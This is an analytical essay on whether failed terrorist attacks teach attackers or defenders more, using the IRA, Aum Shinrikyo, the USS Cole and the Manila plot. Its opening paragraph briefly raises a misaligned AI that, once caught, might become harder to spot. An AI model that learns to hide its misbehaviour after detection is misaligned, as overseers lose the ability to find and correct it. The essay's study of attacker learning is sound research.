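# Do failed attacks teach attackers more than defenders?

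## What would it mean for a failed attack to teach attackers more than defenders?

When an armed group's attack fails, the attackers find out which part of their plan broke, such as a bomb that did not go off or a guard nobody expected. The defenders find out that somebody wants to attack them, and usually get some idea of who and how. Most research on what each side learns belongs to terrorism studies, which took much of its vocabulary from the study of how companies and public agencies learn. Historians ask the same question about failed coups. People who work on AI safety ask it about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. They want to know whether the next incident becomes less likely, or only harder to spot, after developers catch such a system.

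In *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020) argue that attackers learn more from failed attacks than defenders do. Their article runs under the line "Botched terrorist attacks aren't failures for terrorist groups. They're a learning process." It opens with the 2019 Yom Kippur attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, by a man using homemade weapons with some 3-D-printed parts. The weapons jammed three times, which probably saved many lives. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think it would be a mistake to conclude from this that printed guns are no great threat, because armed groups tend to use a new technology badly at first and much better later, while governments react late. They draw the groups' progress as a four-phase adoption curve and compare the early attempts to a start-up that ships an unfinished product and improves it from customers' reactions.

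The article makes a narrower claim than the line above it. It covers new technologies rather than attacks in general, claims only that groups "often" improve, and describes a last phase in which companies and states fight back with an uncertain outcome. The start-up comparison also leaves out the risk of arrest, which attackers face but companies don't face just because customers dislike their product.

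The opposite claim is that defenders learn more from a failed attack. It leaves behind a wrecked device, a phone, perhaps a living suspect. On this view, it also warns defenders where they are weak, with less harm than a successful attack would cause. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) studies unsuccessful attacks against the United States for lessons that intelligence services can use, and remarks that much of terrorism research has concentrated on successful attacks.

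Both claims can be true of the same attack, and probably often are. The disagreement is about which effect is larger.

### Failed attacks and foiled plots

A failed attack here means one that the attackers launched but that missed its aim through error, bad luck or resistance. A foiled plot is one that the authorities stopped before launch. Launching an attack tests things that planning can't. If a bomb fizzles at the target, the group learns something about its detonator, its route and the nerve of the person who carried it. Plotters jailed while still planning learn only that their secrecy was bad, and may not know how it failed.

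Datasets do not always classify cases this way. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, codes a plot as failed if something internal to it went wrong, such as a mechanical mistake or a change of intention, and as foiled if anyone intervened, including family and members of the public. A plot can be coded as both. If a passer-by tackles a gunman in mid-attack, START codes the plot as foiled, but it is a failed attack under the definition above. If a plotter changes his mind before attacking, START codes the plot as failed even though there was no attack.

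Of 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017, START coded 82% as wholly or partly foiled. Only 16 involved a failure of plans, and just six of those involved no partial success or intervention. Of the 114 plots whose progress START could establish, 44 never went beyond declaring an intention or trying to acquire weapons and skills. Another 42 reached the final stage, but 12 of those had come to light when the plotters first talked about them. In most of those 12, undercover officers had supplied inert weapons, so trying to detonate a dummy bomb would have taught the plotters nothing about bombs.

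European figures look similar. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. It records no failed jihadist attacks from 2023 to 2025. Attacks that are launched but fail are therefore rare, and much of what people say about terrorists' failures must be about foiled plots.

### Learning is not the same as change

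An attacker whose second attempt looks different has not necessarily learned anything. Organizational learning means that a group acquires, interprets, shares and stores knowledge, so that its later actions change. Kettle and Mumford, in *Terrorist Learning*, build on this definition and warn against treating learning and change as synonyms. Organizations also change when new people arrive, laws change, or decisions have unplanned effects.

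Armed drones, one of the main examples in Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues' article, show how hard it is to tell whether attackers learned from an earlier failure. In 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo crashed a remote-controlled helicopter while testing it for spraying the nerve agent sarin. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters. Cheap quadcopters had come onto the market in between, which would explain much of the improvement even if nobody in the Islamic State had heard of the helicopter.

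A group can also get worse by learning. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, had counted only changes that benefit the group as learning. Kettle and Mumford's definition includes any knowledge, right or wrong, that informs later terrorist activity. Mumford (2015), in *How Terrorist Groups 'Learn'*, gives the example of bomb-makers who pick up a mixture that detonates too soon. The wider definition is better for asking who gains from a failure, because under RAND's definition an attacker who learns always gains.

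The attackers who learn from a failed attack may not be the ones who carried it out. Two thirds of the American plots in START's data involved a single person, and if that person is dead or in prison, somebody else has to learn from the failure. Kettle and Mumford therefore treat individuals, social groups, organizations and whole generations of militants as possible learners. Mumford gives an example from Northern Ireland, where the Provisional IRA lost members to its own experiments with bombs and later splinter groups such as the Real IRA benefited from what it had learned.

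### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Lessons also differ in depth. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explains the difference with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on or off to keep the room at that temperature. This is single-loop learning, which corrects the error without changing the setting. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 is the right setting. For an attacker, single-loop learning means correcting the method but keeping the strategy, while double-loop learning means revising the strategy or the aims.

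The IRA is an example of the first kind. In the 1970s it made bombs with chemicals in thin rubber balloons, but the chemicals burned through the rubber too quickly for the bombers to get away. The bombers switched to condoms, which are thicker. According to Mumford, the improvement then stalled because members refused to keep large numbers of condoms at home, citing Catholic morals and the anger of their wives and mothers.

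Argyris held that the great majority of learning in organizations is single-loop. People routinely correct their methods but avoid questioning the objective, because doing so is liable to get some person or department into trouble. He was writing about companies, but there is no obvious reason why police forces and intelligence agencies should be exempt, and defenders' learning can be shallow for the same reasons as attackers'. Whether jihadist groups are capable of deeper, double-loop learning is disputed. Fürstenberg and Görzig (2020), in *Learning in a Double Loop*, note that others have often denied it, and they reopen the question using al-Qaeda as a case.

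Double-loop learning can make an attacker far more dangerous, and the best-known possible example is Hitler's change of strategy after his failed putsch of 1923. Such learning can also end the attacks. *Deradicalization through Double-Loop Learning* (Goerzig 2019) describes how the Egyptian group Gamaa Islamiya gave up violence. Its imprisoned leaders declared a ceasefire in July 1997, but some members outside prison carried on under orders from the year before, and that November they killed more than 60 people at Luxor. By March 1999 the leaders in Egypt and abroad all backed the ceasefire, and the group later published books arguing that its campaign had been based on a misreading of religious texts and had failed to achieve its goals. Imprisoned leaders have reasons to sound reformed, and Goerzig acknowledges that scholars often doubt such conversions, but Luxor was the group's last violent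 act.

### A way of keeping score

It helps to put the two sides' lessons into one sum. What follows is a home-made simplification, not a formula from the terrorism literature. Let s be the chance that the attacker can try again after failing. Let A be the factor by which the attacker's learning raises the next attempt's chance of success, and D the factor by which the defender's response changes that chance. Then:

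(risk of a successful next attempt) ÷ (risk of a successful first attempt) = s × A × D

Failure helps the attacker only if the product exceeds 1. Suppose the first attempt had a 10% chance of success. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What happens after the failure | s | A | D | s × A × D | Risk of a successful second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The defender makes arrests and closes the gap | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |
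| The defender never notices | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| The defender makes arrests, then relaxes | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 18% |
| The attacker learns the wrong lesson | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.6% |

In the first row, the attacker learns more than the defender. The attacker's learning triples the chance of success and the defender's response halves it, so a second attempt would have a 15% chance of success, up from 10%. The attacker is still worse off, because there is a 60% chance that no second attempt happens. The side that learns more can therefore end up worse off, since arrests can determine who gains without changing who learned more.

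No attempt can have more than a 100% chance of success, so s × A × D also has a limit, which is s divided by the first attempt's chance of success. For an attacker whose first plan had a 60% chance and who has a 40% chance of trying again, the limit is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, so no amount of learning will make the failure a net gain. The limit is higher when the first attempt's chance was lower, so attackers whose first attempts were least likely to succeed can gain the most from failure.

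D should be below 1, since a warned defender should defend better. It rises above 1 if the failure makes defenders complacent, for instance if officials cut the guards because the locks held. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues express a similar worry, that observers will underrate the Halle attack. But they mostly describe governments responding late, which leaves D at 1 for a while without raising it.

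An arrest does not reduce s to zero. Europol puts the average prison sentence for terrorist offences in EU proceedings that ended in 2025 at six years, and several of the people convicted that year had earlier convictions for terrorism or other crimes. The average includes people who raised money or spread propaganda, so it is a poor guide to the sentences bombers receive. Europol also warns that released prisoners could bring back operational experience. In such cases, prison delays the second attempt but may not prevent it.

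The sum covers only the next attempt and treats every success as equally harmful. D applies only to a defended target, but an attacker may move to a different one, which researchers call substitution. The three factors also aren't independent, since a group clever enough to escape arrest probably also learns fast.

### What would settle it, and why famous cases mislead

To estimate s, A and D properly, a researcher would want a list of attackers who failed at a first attempt, including those who then gave up. The list would have to record whether each attacker tried again and how it went, what both sides changed in between, and whether the failure prompted those changes. The researcher would also need to compare these attackers with others who had not failed, because groups may improve simply with practice or better equipment. The available data fall well short of this. Kettle and Mumford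 quote the RAND researchers as calling the lack of data on terrorist learning a "major handicap".

Most people instead have a handful of famous cases, such as al-Qaeda's revised plots or Hitler's road from the putsch to the chancellorship. The invented numbers show how badly these can mislead. If 1,000 attackers each have a 10% chance of succeeding at the first attempt, 900 fail. Under the first row of the table, 360 of those try again with a 15% chance each, so 54 succeed and 306 fail twice. The other 540 never try again. Historians write about the 54, and a reader who knows only those cases will conclude that attackers learn a great deal from failure, even though in this example a first failure cut an attacker's chance of success by 40%, from 10% to 6%.

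Luck makes the problem worse, and Mumford says that luck and chance are a key issue that people overlook in terrorist learning. If A and D are both 1, neither side learns anything, but 36 of the 360 still succeed at the second try. Someone who overlooked luck would take each of those successes as evidence that the attackers had learned from failure.

The missing cases are hard to recover. Crenshaw and LaFree, in *Countering Terrorism*, call publicly known attacks "the proverbial tip of the iceberg", and say that failed and foiled plots are harder to study and generally have less impact on opinion and policy. Mumford mentions in passing that British agencies have spent much time and energy on new threats that burn out very quickly. Those attackers belong on the list, but few people outside the agencies will know their names. START works from public sources and concedes that its data may omit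 what only intelligence services know, which would include some of the defenders' quieter successes. Both gaps probably make attackers look like better learners than they are.

A famous case can still be informative if the attackers explain in papers or testimony why they changed the plan, and the defender's files show what it did with the warning. Without the attackers' explanation, the change could be due to luck or new personnel, and D can't be estimated without the defender's files.

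## How do attackers turn a failure into a better attempt?

A failed attack improves the next one only if somebody notices what went wrong, works out why, and gets the answer to the next attackers, who may not have joined the group yet. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), by Jackson and colleagues at RAND, divides this work into four processes: acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. It borrows the model from research on ordinary organizations and applies it to five groups, including the Provisional IRA and Aum Shinrikyo. The processes can happen in different orders, but all four have to work for the group to learn, rather than just one of its members.

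The researchers picked groups with a reputation for innovation. They mention weak learners only in passing, such as the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about 100 members, was active for two years and did not recover from the capture of its leaders. The study is therefore good evidence of how groups learn, but a poor guide to how often they do.

Its main illustration is the IRA's mortars. Early in the IRA's campaign, the British strengthened their army bases and police stations, which made them increasingly hard to attack with the weapons the group had. So the IRA began building mortars in local workshops. Some of the early shells landed in residential areas and schools and killed civilians. Others did not explode, or exploded in the tube and killed the IRA's own members. The group kept changing the design. On 28 February 1985 it killed nine police officers in a mortar attack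 on their station at Newry, and in the 1990s it fired mortars at 10 Downing Street and Heathrow Airport.

### Finding out what broke

People who fire a mortar can often see where the shell lands and learn from each shot. RAND calls this learning by doing and notes that groups often do it without any system. Some groups were more deliberate, including the IRA and Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in Southeast Asia, which both held reviews after their operations. Almost half of the 38 bombs in Jemaah Islamiyah's Christmas Eve 2000 operation failed to go off, but the group's later bombs were substantially more reliable.

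Explosions destroy a lot of the evidence, so a group usually can't recover the details of how a bomb performed and has to reason from what people saw and from theories about what probably happened. The best witnesses may also be dead or in custody, where the police can question them but the group can't. Groups can easily study other people's failures, but outsiders see the effects of an attack and seldom the reasons for them.

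Defenders can also misread this stage, because attackers may learn what they wanted to know from an attack that achieves very little. In November 1984 the IRA attacked a security forces' base with a single mortar. Toby Harnden, whose history of the IRA in South Armagh is one of RAND's sources, suggests that this was a rehearsal for the attack in Newry three months later, when the group used nine.

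### Working out why

Seeing that a shell missed is much easier than knowing why. The IRA members who fired the mortars could improve their tactics on their own, but they probably had to report technical faults to the group's engineers, who could interpret them. Learning from a failure therefore takes expertise and, according to RAND, also time to think and leaders who are willing to hear that something isn't working. Some leaders care too much about looking successful to discuss failures. The IRA's leadership was reportedly more inclined to justify a unit's failed experiment than to punish the unit for it, which encouraged people to keep experimenting but may have hurt the group's wider strategy.

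Even an open-minded group with good engineers can misdiagnose a failure, because it is hard to link a result to its real cause. Organizational researchers call this difficulty "causal ambiguity." A group may change its bomb, route and target all at once while the police are making changes too, and luck also affects the result. Secrecy and danger skew people's judgment further. RAND's researchers suggest that intelligence agencies could exploit this by persuading a group that an effective tactic had failed, but they concede that this would take detailed knowledge of how the group thinks and could backfire without it.

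There is less evidence about how terrorists interpret their attacks than about any other part of how they learn. RAND's team found little in the published literature on how the five groups it studied judged whether an operation had succeeded or failed, or on what changed as a result. Researchers can see a failed attack and a later, better one, but they mostly have to guess how the group reasoned from one to the other.

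### Telling the people who need to know

When more members hear about a failure, one of them is more likely to understand it, but the police are also more likely to hear about it. Patrizio Peci, a leader of the Italian Red Brigades, described how this trade-off changes as a group grows. RAND quotes him as saying that in a small group "the mistakes leading to the capture of comrades are studied". He said there was less discussion in a larger organization divided into separate compartments, and everyone ended up doing more or less what they wanted.

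The IRA had the same problem. It began with a fairly open structure, in which many members met often, and later reorganized into small cells so that one informer could do less damage. The change was never complete, and members continued to move and talk between cells because some skills can only be passed on face to face. The group also put specialists in dedicated units, where they could share what they knew without telling everyone else.

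The IRA's South Armagh brigade, whose members worked together for many years, made fewer mistakes and lost fewer people to arrest than any other IRA brigade. RAND plausibly attributes this to stable membership, but the brigade also operated right on the border with the Irish Republic, where its members could quickly get beyond the British army's reach. The low number of arrests probably also helped keep the membership stable.

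### Keeping the lesson after people have gone

Young groups keep nearly everything they know in members' heads. Older ones also use manuals, training courses and established routines, so they can lose less when police arrest an expert. RAND describes two such arrests in the IRA. Police in Northern Ireland traced electronic parts from the group's bombs to an American engineer who was developing anti-aircraft missiles for it, and the early results of his work were lost when he was arrested. Gabriel Cleary, the IRA's director of engineering, was caught in 1987 during a failed attempt to import arms and spent five years in prison, but the IRA kept introducing better mortars during that time.

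So the defender's response to a failure can reduce A, the factor for the attacker's learning, as well as s, the chance of another try. The effect on A depends on whom the police arrest and how many other people know what that person knows. Groups can limit the loss by spreading knowledge among more people. After Israel targeted Yahya Ayyash, the main bomb-maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, Hamas trained more bomb-makers and dispersed them. Groups can also write their knowledge down, but the police may find the manual. Researchers know about many such manuals only because the authorities seized them.

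The IRA's great advantage was that it lasted. Soule's *Tiocfaidh ár lá* follows British operations against it from 1969 to 1998. Individual members went to prison or died, but for the IRA as a whole, s stayed close to 1 for almost thirty years. Early in that period, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British army did, but the number of members it lost per bombing fell over time. Learning from failures may not explain all of that improvement, because the IRA also learned from attacks that worked and had some arms from Libya.

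The IRA used much of what it learned to keep up with its opponents. When the British found ways to stop it from setting off bombs remotely, IRA engineers looked for a way around them, and this happened several times. A group in that position may learn quickly, with A well above 1 every time, and still be no more likely to succeed because D falls just as fast.

### Aum Shinrikyo, which could afford to fail

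Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and privacy than most violent groups. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the cult to a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1989 it had about 4,000 members. The cult tried to make biological weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, but made repeated errors. CNAS (2011), whose research included interviews with former members, reports that one man fell into a vat of botulinum toxin and nearly drowned. He survived, which suggests that the vat's contents were not very toxic.

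RAND attributes the biological failures to a lack of practical skill. The cult collected plenty of scientific literature but seems to have been determined to work everything out on its own. It had extensive contacts in Russia but didn't use them to look for people who had worked on such weapons. The research also stayed within a small circle around Asahara, so few people could tell him that the programme wasn't working.

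Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not deter the cult. It was also developing chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. The chemical weapons often failed too, and Bleek reports that the cult tried to assassinate individuals with several chemical agents and never succeeded. But its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands more ill, according to CNAS.

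The cult did learn that biology was beyond it, but it had two programmes running side by side, and continuing the one that gets results takes much less insight than working out what is wrong with the other. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks by Aum between 1990 and 1995, and cautions that parts of its activities remain poorly understood. A group that can keep attacking without anyone stopping it can also succeed without learning much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten attacks has a 10% chance of success and that the attackers learn nothing between them. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

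Nobody stopped Aum during those five years. People living near its facilities complained to environmental agencies about strange smells and emissions, but the authorities did not realize what the smells meant. The defenders received warnings from the cult's failures and could have learned a great deal from them, but they didn't, so D stayed at about 1.

### The four-phase adoption curve

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues begin their drone example with the remote-controlled helicopter that Aum crashed in 1994. Their adoption curve has four phases. In early adoption, a group tries a new technology and does badly. In iteration, companies improve the technology for their ordinary customers, which helps the group, though it still has prominent setbacks. In the breakthrough phase, the group's success rate rises significantly. In the final phase, competition, companies and governments develop countermeasures,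 and the group and its opponents keep adapting to each other. The article applies the curve to armed drones and to what it calls "virtual plotters", members of the Islamic State who directed attackers abroad over the internet.

| Phase | Armed drones | Attacks directed over the internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early adoption | Aum's helicopter crashes on its second trial | Anwar al-Awlaki of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula inspires followers online but hardly ever coordinates their attacks |
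| Iteration | In 2011 the American authorities arrest Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with model aircraft | Junaid Hussain of the Islamic State contacts recruits through Twitter, and the authorities arrest almost all of them |
| Breakthrough | The Islamic State films from drones in 2014 and kills with one in 2016 | The Islamic State makes more use of secure messaging apps and directs bombings in Brussels and Germany in 2016 |
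| Competition | By 2018, 155 manufacturers make counter-drone systems, but attackers still seem to have the upper hand | Social media companies get much better at removing the group's material |

The drone column is weak evidence for learning from failure. It links a Japanese cult, a lone American and the Islamic State, and cheap quadcopters account for much of the improvement between them. Ferdaus, the American, never launched anything, so his was a foiled plot rather than a failed attack, and his chances of success were questionable, according to the article. The curve has a similar weakness because companies are responsible for much of the improvement in its iteration phase.

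The other column is better evidence that attackers learn from failure. Hussain and his successors all belonged to the Islamic State. The authorities could notice his messages on Twitter, and his recruits went to prison. Later planners relied more on secure apps, and some of their attackers got through. This looks like single-loop learning from foiled plots, but encrypted messaging was also spreading among the general public in those years, so the Islamic State might have moved to it even if all of Hussain's recruits had stayed free.

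Both examples, which Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe as retrospectives, ended in a breakthrough. Like other famous cases, they leave out the groups that failed and gave up. Aum's biological programme, which had early failures and years of setbacks but no breakthrough, would have been a good example to include. The curve also has no time limit, so its defenders could say of any technology stuck in phase one that the breakthrough hasn't come yet. Until somebody counts the technologies that armed groups tried and dropped, the curve is little more than a sensible warning against laughing at a bungled first attempt.

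### Know-how that nobody can download

In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, Kenney (2008) concluded that Islamist militants do learn, but not particularly well. He drew on court documents and on interviews he conducted in 2007 with 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including officials, journalists, Muslim activists and some current or former militants. Most of the militants' changes were routine, such as how they communicated or whether they attacked well-guarded or easier targets. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001, Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 contained basic errors. The Madrid bombers were so careless that investigators quickly pieced the conspiracy together and prevented further attacks.

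Kenney explains this with two Greek words. *Techne* is technical knowledge that a teacher or a manual can set out in steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Metis* is practical know-how, which people gain only by doing. RAND makes a similar distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, but *metis* also depends on the place. Skill in guerrilla warfare in Afghanistan is little use to someone who has to live unnoticed in a Western city. Two of the men al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the September 11 attacks had fought in Bosnia and trained in Afghanistan, but they had trouble renting an apartment in southern California.

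The internet can spread *techne* (technical knowledge) but, on Kenney's account, not *metis* (skill gained through practice). His fieldwork predates the Islamic State's virtual planners, who Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues report could guide an attacker through every step, including choosing the target and timing. In their most detailed example, though, the planner mainly talked a frightened man out of giving up. Such coaching can provide nerve and perhaps some judgment, but not the experience of having built a bomb.

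Attackers find it hard to practise without being noticed. Kenney describes this dilemma in a later article under the same title, the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). Building and testing bombs exposes attackers to neighbours and police, but without practice they make mistakes that alert officers can spot. Some trainers let their students fire weapons or set off bombs only on the last day, which protects the camp but leaves the students with almost no practice. The attack itself may then be their first serious rehearsal, and if they die in it, their know-how is lost.

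The need for practice is another reason A and s tend to move together. The IRA could practise because it had safe places to work and people who survived to try again. European jihadists mostly carried out single attacks, and many intended to die. A low s therefore helps the defender by preventing some second attempts and making the remaining ones less skilful.

### London in 2005, London and Glasgow in 2007

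Kenney compares two groups of attackers in Britain. On 7 July 2005 four men bombed three Underground trains and a bus in London, and 56 people died, including the bombers. In the summer of 2007 a group that included medical doctors tried to set off car bombs in London's West End and then attacked Glasgow airport, but killed no bystanders. According to the National Institute of Justice article, the doctors were better educated, but the "petty criminals" of 2005 were better at making bombs. The article attributes much of the 2005 group's success to their having grown up in Britain, which helped them travel and buy materials without attracting the police.

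Growing up in Britain can't be the whole explanation, because the 2007 attackers had been living there too. The more obvious difference is that two of the 2005 bombers, Mohammed Siddique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, had received some training in Pakistan. Kenney says this merely added to their local knowledge, but the 2007 attackers had trouble with their bombs, not with finding their way around London. His argument about practice fits the comparison better than his argument about local knowledge.

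The two attacks also don't fit the expectation that terrorism improves steadily. The 2007 attackers had a successful attack in the same city to copy, but they did far worse. The men who could have taught them had died in 2005. After failing in London, they attacked Glasgow the next day using a different method, but a day is very little time to work out why a bomb failed, let alone practise building a better one.

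Kenney's evidence is also biased, because court documents describe people whom the police caught or identified, who are more likely than others to have been careless. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since RAND found capable learners after choosing groups known for innovation, while Kenney relied heavily on criminal cases and found incompetent attackers. Kenney also warns that poor tradecraft is no reason to underestimate the threat. The Madrid bombers, for example, killed nearly 200 people despite being sloppy.

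### What capture teaches the person captured

In *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (2011), Anwar and Loughran followed young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia and compared how likely they thought arrest was before and after they were arrested or got away with a crime. An arrest raised their estimate, but by less for those with more experience of crime, who already had much evidence about the risk. If attackers react the same way, capture lowers s a little even after release, and lowers it least for the most experienced.

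The effect on jihadists may be even smaller. Kenney found that some militants thought they didn't need to be careful because Allah had already decided their fate. Someone who believes that may not care much if their estimated chance of arrest changes.

Custody can also make people better at crime. In *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (2009), Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen studied young people in juvenile facilities in Florida. They found that for several offences, including burglary and drug crimes, serving time alongside others who had committed the same kind of crime made those with a history of it more likely to go back to it. They found little sign that people took up kinds of crime that were new to them.

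Neither study covers terrorists, and teenage burglars are only loosely comparable to them. But ordinary criminal skill can be useful to an attacker. The National Institute of Justice article describes how the Madrid bombers got their explosives through contacts in the drug trade. If the Florida result carried over to terrorism, putting two convicted bomb-makers on the same prison wing would be worse than putting a bomb-maker with a burglar.

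## What did al-Qaeda and its opponents each change after plots that failed?

Al-Qaeda's plots against American targets are among the few with evidence from both sides. Captured members explained why they changed their plans, and the 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up in 2002, examined government files to find out what officials had known. The evidence about the attackers is weaker. *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, a chapter of the Commission's 2004 report, warns that the commissioners relied heavily on interrogation reports and could neither question the prisoners nor talk to the interrogators. The CIA had tortured the most important of those prisoners, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who also tended to put himself at the center of his accounts.

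### The boat that sank

In late 1998 Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi member of al-Qaeda, proposed attacking an American ship off Yemen. Osama bin Laden approved and later sent money. When Nashiri had trouble finding American warships off Yemen's western coast, bin Laden told him to try the port of Aden in the south. On 3 January 2000 Nashiri's team sent a small boat full of explosives towards the destroyer USS The Sullivans, but they had overloaded the boat and it sank.

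Accounts differ on how public the recovery was. *From Threat to Threat* (2004), another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, says the team recovered its equipment without anybody finding out. In *Attack on USS Cole (DDG-67)*, Cox (2020), the US Navy's director of history, writes that the boat got stuck in the mud and a crane had to lift it out in plain view. He thinks Yemen's security services missed this, ignored it or were complicit.

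The attackers then changed very little. According to a 2003 indictment summarized by the Department of Justice, they salvaged the explosives, strengthened the boat and began planning another attack. They kept the port, the method and the kind of target. On 12 October 2000 two men brought a boat alongside another destroyer, USS Cole, made friendly gestures to the crew and blew up their boat, killing 17 sailors and wounding about 40. This was an easy case of single-loop learning. Attackers often can't tell why a bomb failed, but these attackers had a good idea why their first boat had sunk.

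The Americans changed nothing after the first attempt because nobody in the United States knew about it until after the second, according to Cox. The Navy had begun refuelling at Aden in January 1999. Its ships had made 27 refuelling stops there, according to Perl and O'Rourke's 2001 report to Congress, *Terrorist Attack on USS Cole*.

The first sign that Americans had learned of the attempt dates from a month after the Cole attack. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Yemeni investigators said on 11 November 2000 that a detainee had described a plan to bomb The Sullivans. The site is a weak source, but the date fits the 9/11 Commission's account, in which the Yemenis gave the FBI new information from interrogations that day. By 21 December, the CIA had included the failed attempt in a timeline that it showed to senior officials. A partly redacted CIA e-mail from May 2001 still described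 the target as "possibly" The Sullivans (National Security Archive, 2001).

An earlier warning might not have saved the Cole. General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the region, testified that he had received no specific threat information about Aden and that his forces would have acted on any, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The State Department had called Yemen a haven for terrorists in April 2000, but Navy ships kept refueling there. The Cole was already at the second of four alert levels, which includes precautions against small boats. The Navy's own investigation found that the crew had skipped many procedures in the ship's security plan, but that following them would not have prevented the attack. So a warning would probably have helped only if it had persuaded the Navy to refuel somewhere else.

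The Americans did react to the plots they knew about. In the weeks before the boat sank, Jordanian police had arrested 16 people who were planning to attack tourists, and US customs officers had caught Ahmed Ressam, who intended to bomb Los Angeles airport, bringing explosives off a ferry from Canada. During the alert, Washington officials met daily, and the FBI requested an unprecedented number of special wiretaps and briefed other agencies in person about its investigations. Afterwards it went back to telling them very little. In March 2000 senior officials agreed to give the CIA more money, crack down on terrorist organizations in the United States and tighten controls on the Canadian border. None of these measures would have protected a ship in Aden, and according to the 9/11 Commission, the border changes were only beginning to take effect by September 2001.

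The military changed how it protected ships only after a successful attack, the bombing of the USS Cole. PBS's *The U.S.S. Cole Investigation* reports that a Pentagon commission then recommended better protection for ships, aircraft and troops in transit. The commission also concluded that the Defense Department had not put enough resources into combating terrorism, according to the U.S. Navy's *Attacks on USS Cole spurred DIA's counterterrorism mission* (2014). Nashiri's next successful attack on a ship, in October 2002, was against a French oil tanker, the Limburg. His original idea in 1998 had also been to attack a tanker, and bin Laden was the one who wanted a warship, so the Limburg attack may not have been a switch to a less protected target.

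For the attempt on The Sullivans, s was close to 1 because nobody was arrested for it. A was above 1 by an unknown amount, and D was 1. These conditions strongly favored the attackers. Even after the Cole attack, its organizers still had some chance of trying again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Indictments Won in Attack on Cole*, Yemen arrested Jamal al-Badawi and Fahd al-Quso within weeks, but both escaped from prison in 2003. *Twenty Years After the USS Cole Attack* reports that Yemen held at least seven of the perpetrators accountable but later released them all, and some returned to militancy.

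### From Manila to the planes operation

In 1994 Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and his nephew Ramzi Yousef moved to Manila and began planning to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific in a two-day period. They flew on some of the routes to study them, and Yousef tested his bombs in a cinema and on a Philippine Airlines flight to Tokyo, killing one passenger. In January 1995 the Philippine authorities discovered the bomb-making operation, and the next month Pakistani police arrested Yousef in Islamabad. Mohammed had returned to his government job in Qatar, where he stayed for another year before fleeing to Afghanistan.

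The authorities broke up the main attack before its launch, but the plotters had learned much more from it than plotters usually learn from a foiled plot. They had already tested their bombs and the airport checks, and one of the two planners was still free.

In mid-1996 Mohammed offered bin Laden several ideas, including training pilots to crash airliners into buildings in the United States. Over the next four years he and his new partners kept some parts of the Manila plot and dropped others.

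| | Manila plot, 1994–95 | Planes operation, as carried out in 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | American airliners, several at nearly the same time | The same |
| Dropped | Bombs on board, planted by people who would get off | Hijackers use the aircraft themselves as weapons and die in the attack |
| Added | A few friends with little money | Al-Qaeda's money, training camps and volunteers |
| Scaled down | 12 aircraft | Four aircraft, after a proposal for ten |

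Mohammed proposed using ten aircraft. By his account, nine would have hit targets on both American coasts. He would have landed the tenth himself, killed the adult male passengers and given a speech. Al-Qaeda's leaders doubted that such a large, complicated plan would work, but in spring 1999 they approved the basic idea without the speech.

Then Mohammed split the plan in two, because two of the men chosen for the operation were Yemenis and unlikely to get American visas. Saudis would fly planes into American targets, and Yemenis would blow up airliners on Pacific routes, as in the Manila plot but with suicide bombers. Bin Laden cancelled the Pacific attacks in spring 2000, apparently because they would be too hard to coordinate with the American ones.

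Mohammed's account suggests that he learned to be more realistic, with some help from bin Laden, but another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, told interrogators nearly the opposite. According to the Commission's *Notes to Chapter 5*, Abu Zubaydah said Mohammed had first proposed a smaller plan and bin Laden urged him to enlarge it. Mohammed's account of his own lessons is doubtful for another reason too. He said Yousef's 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had taught him that explosives could be problematic, yet the next year he was planning to use them on 12 airliners.

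What Khalid Sheikh Mohammed learned from the Manila plot explains only part of the improvement. By his account, he and Yousef began to think of aircraft as weapons while working on that plot, and the idea was important. But he needed al-Qaeda for money and for people willing to die. He also needed pilots who could live unnoticed in the United States. In late 1999, four former Hamburg students who had hoped to fight in Chechnya arrived in Kandahar. They spoke English and were used to life in the West, which made them much better suited to the job than most of al-Qaeda's veterans. Part of the improvement therefore came from new recruits, whom al-Qaeda gained largely by luck.

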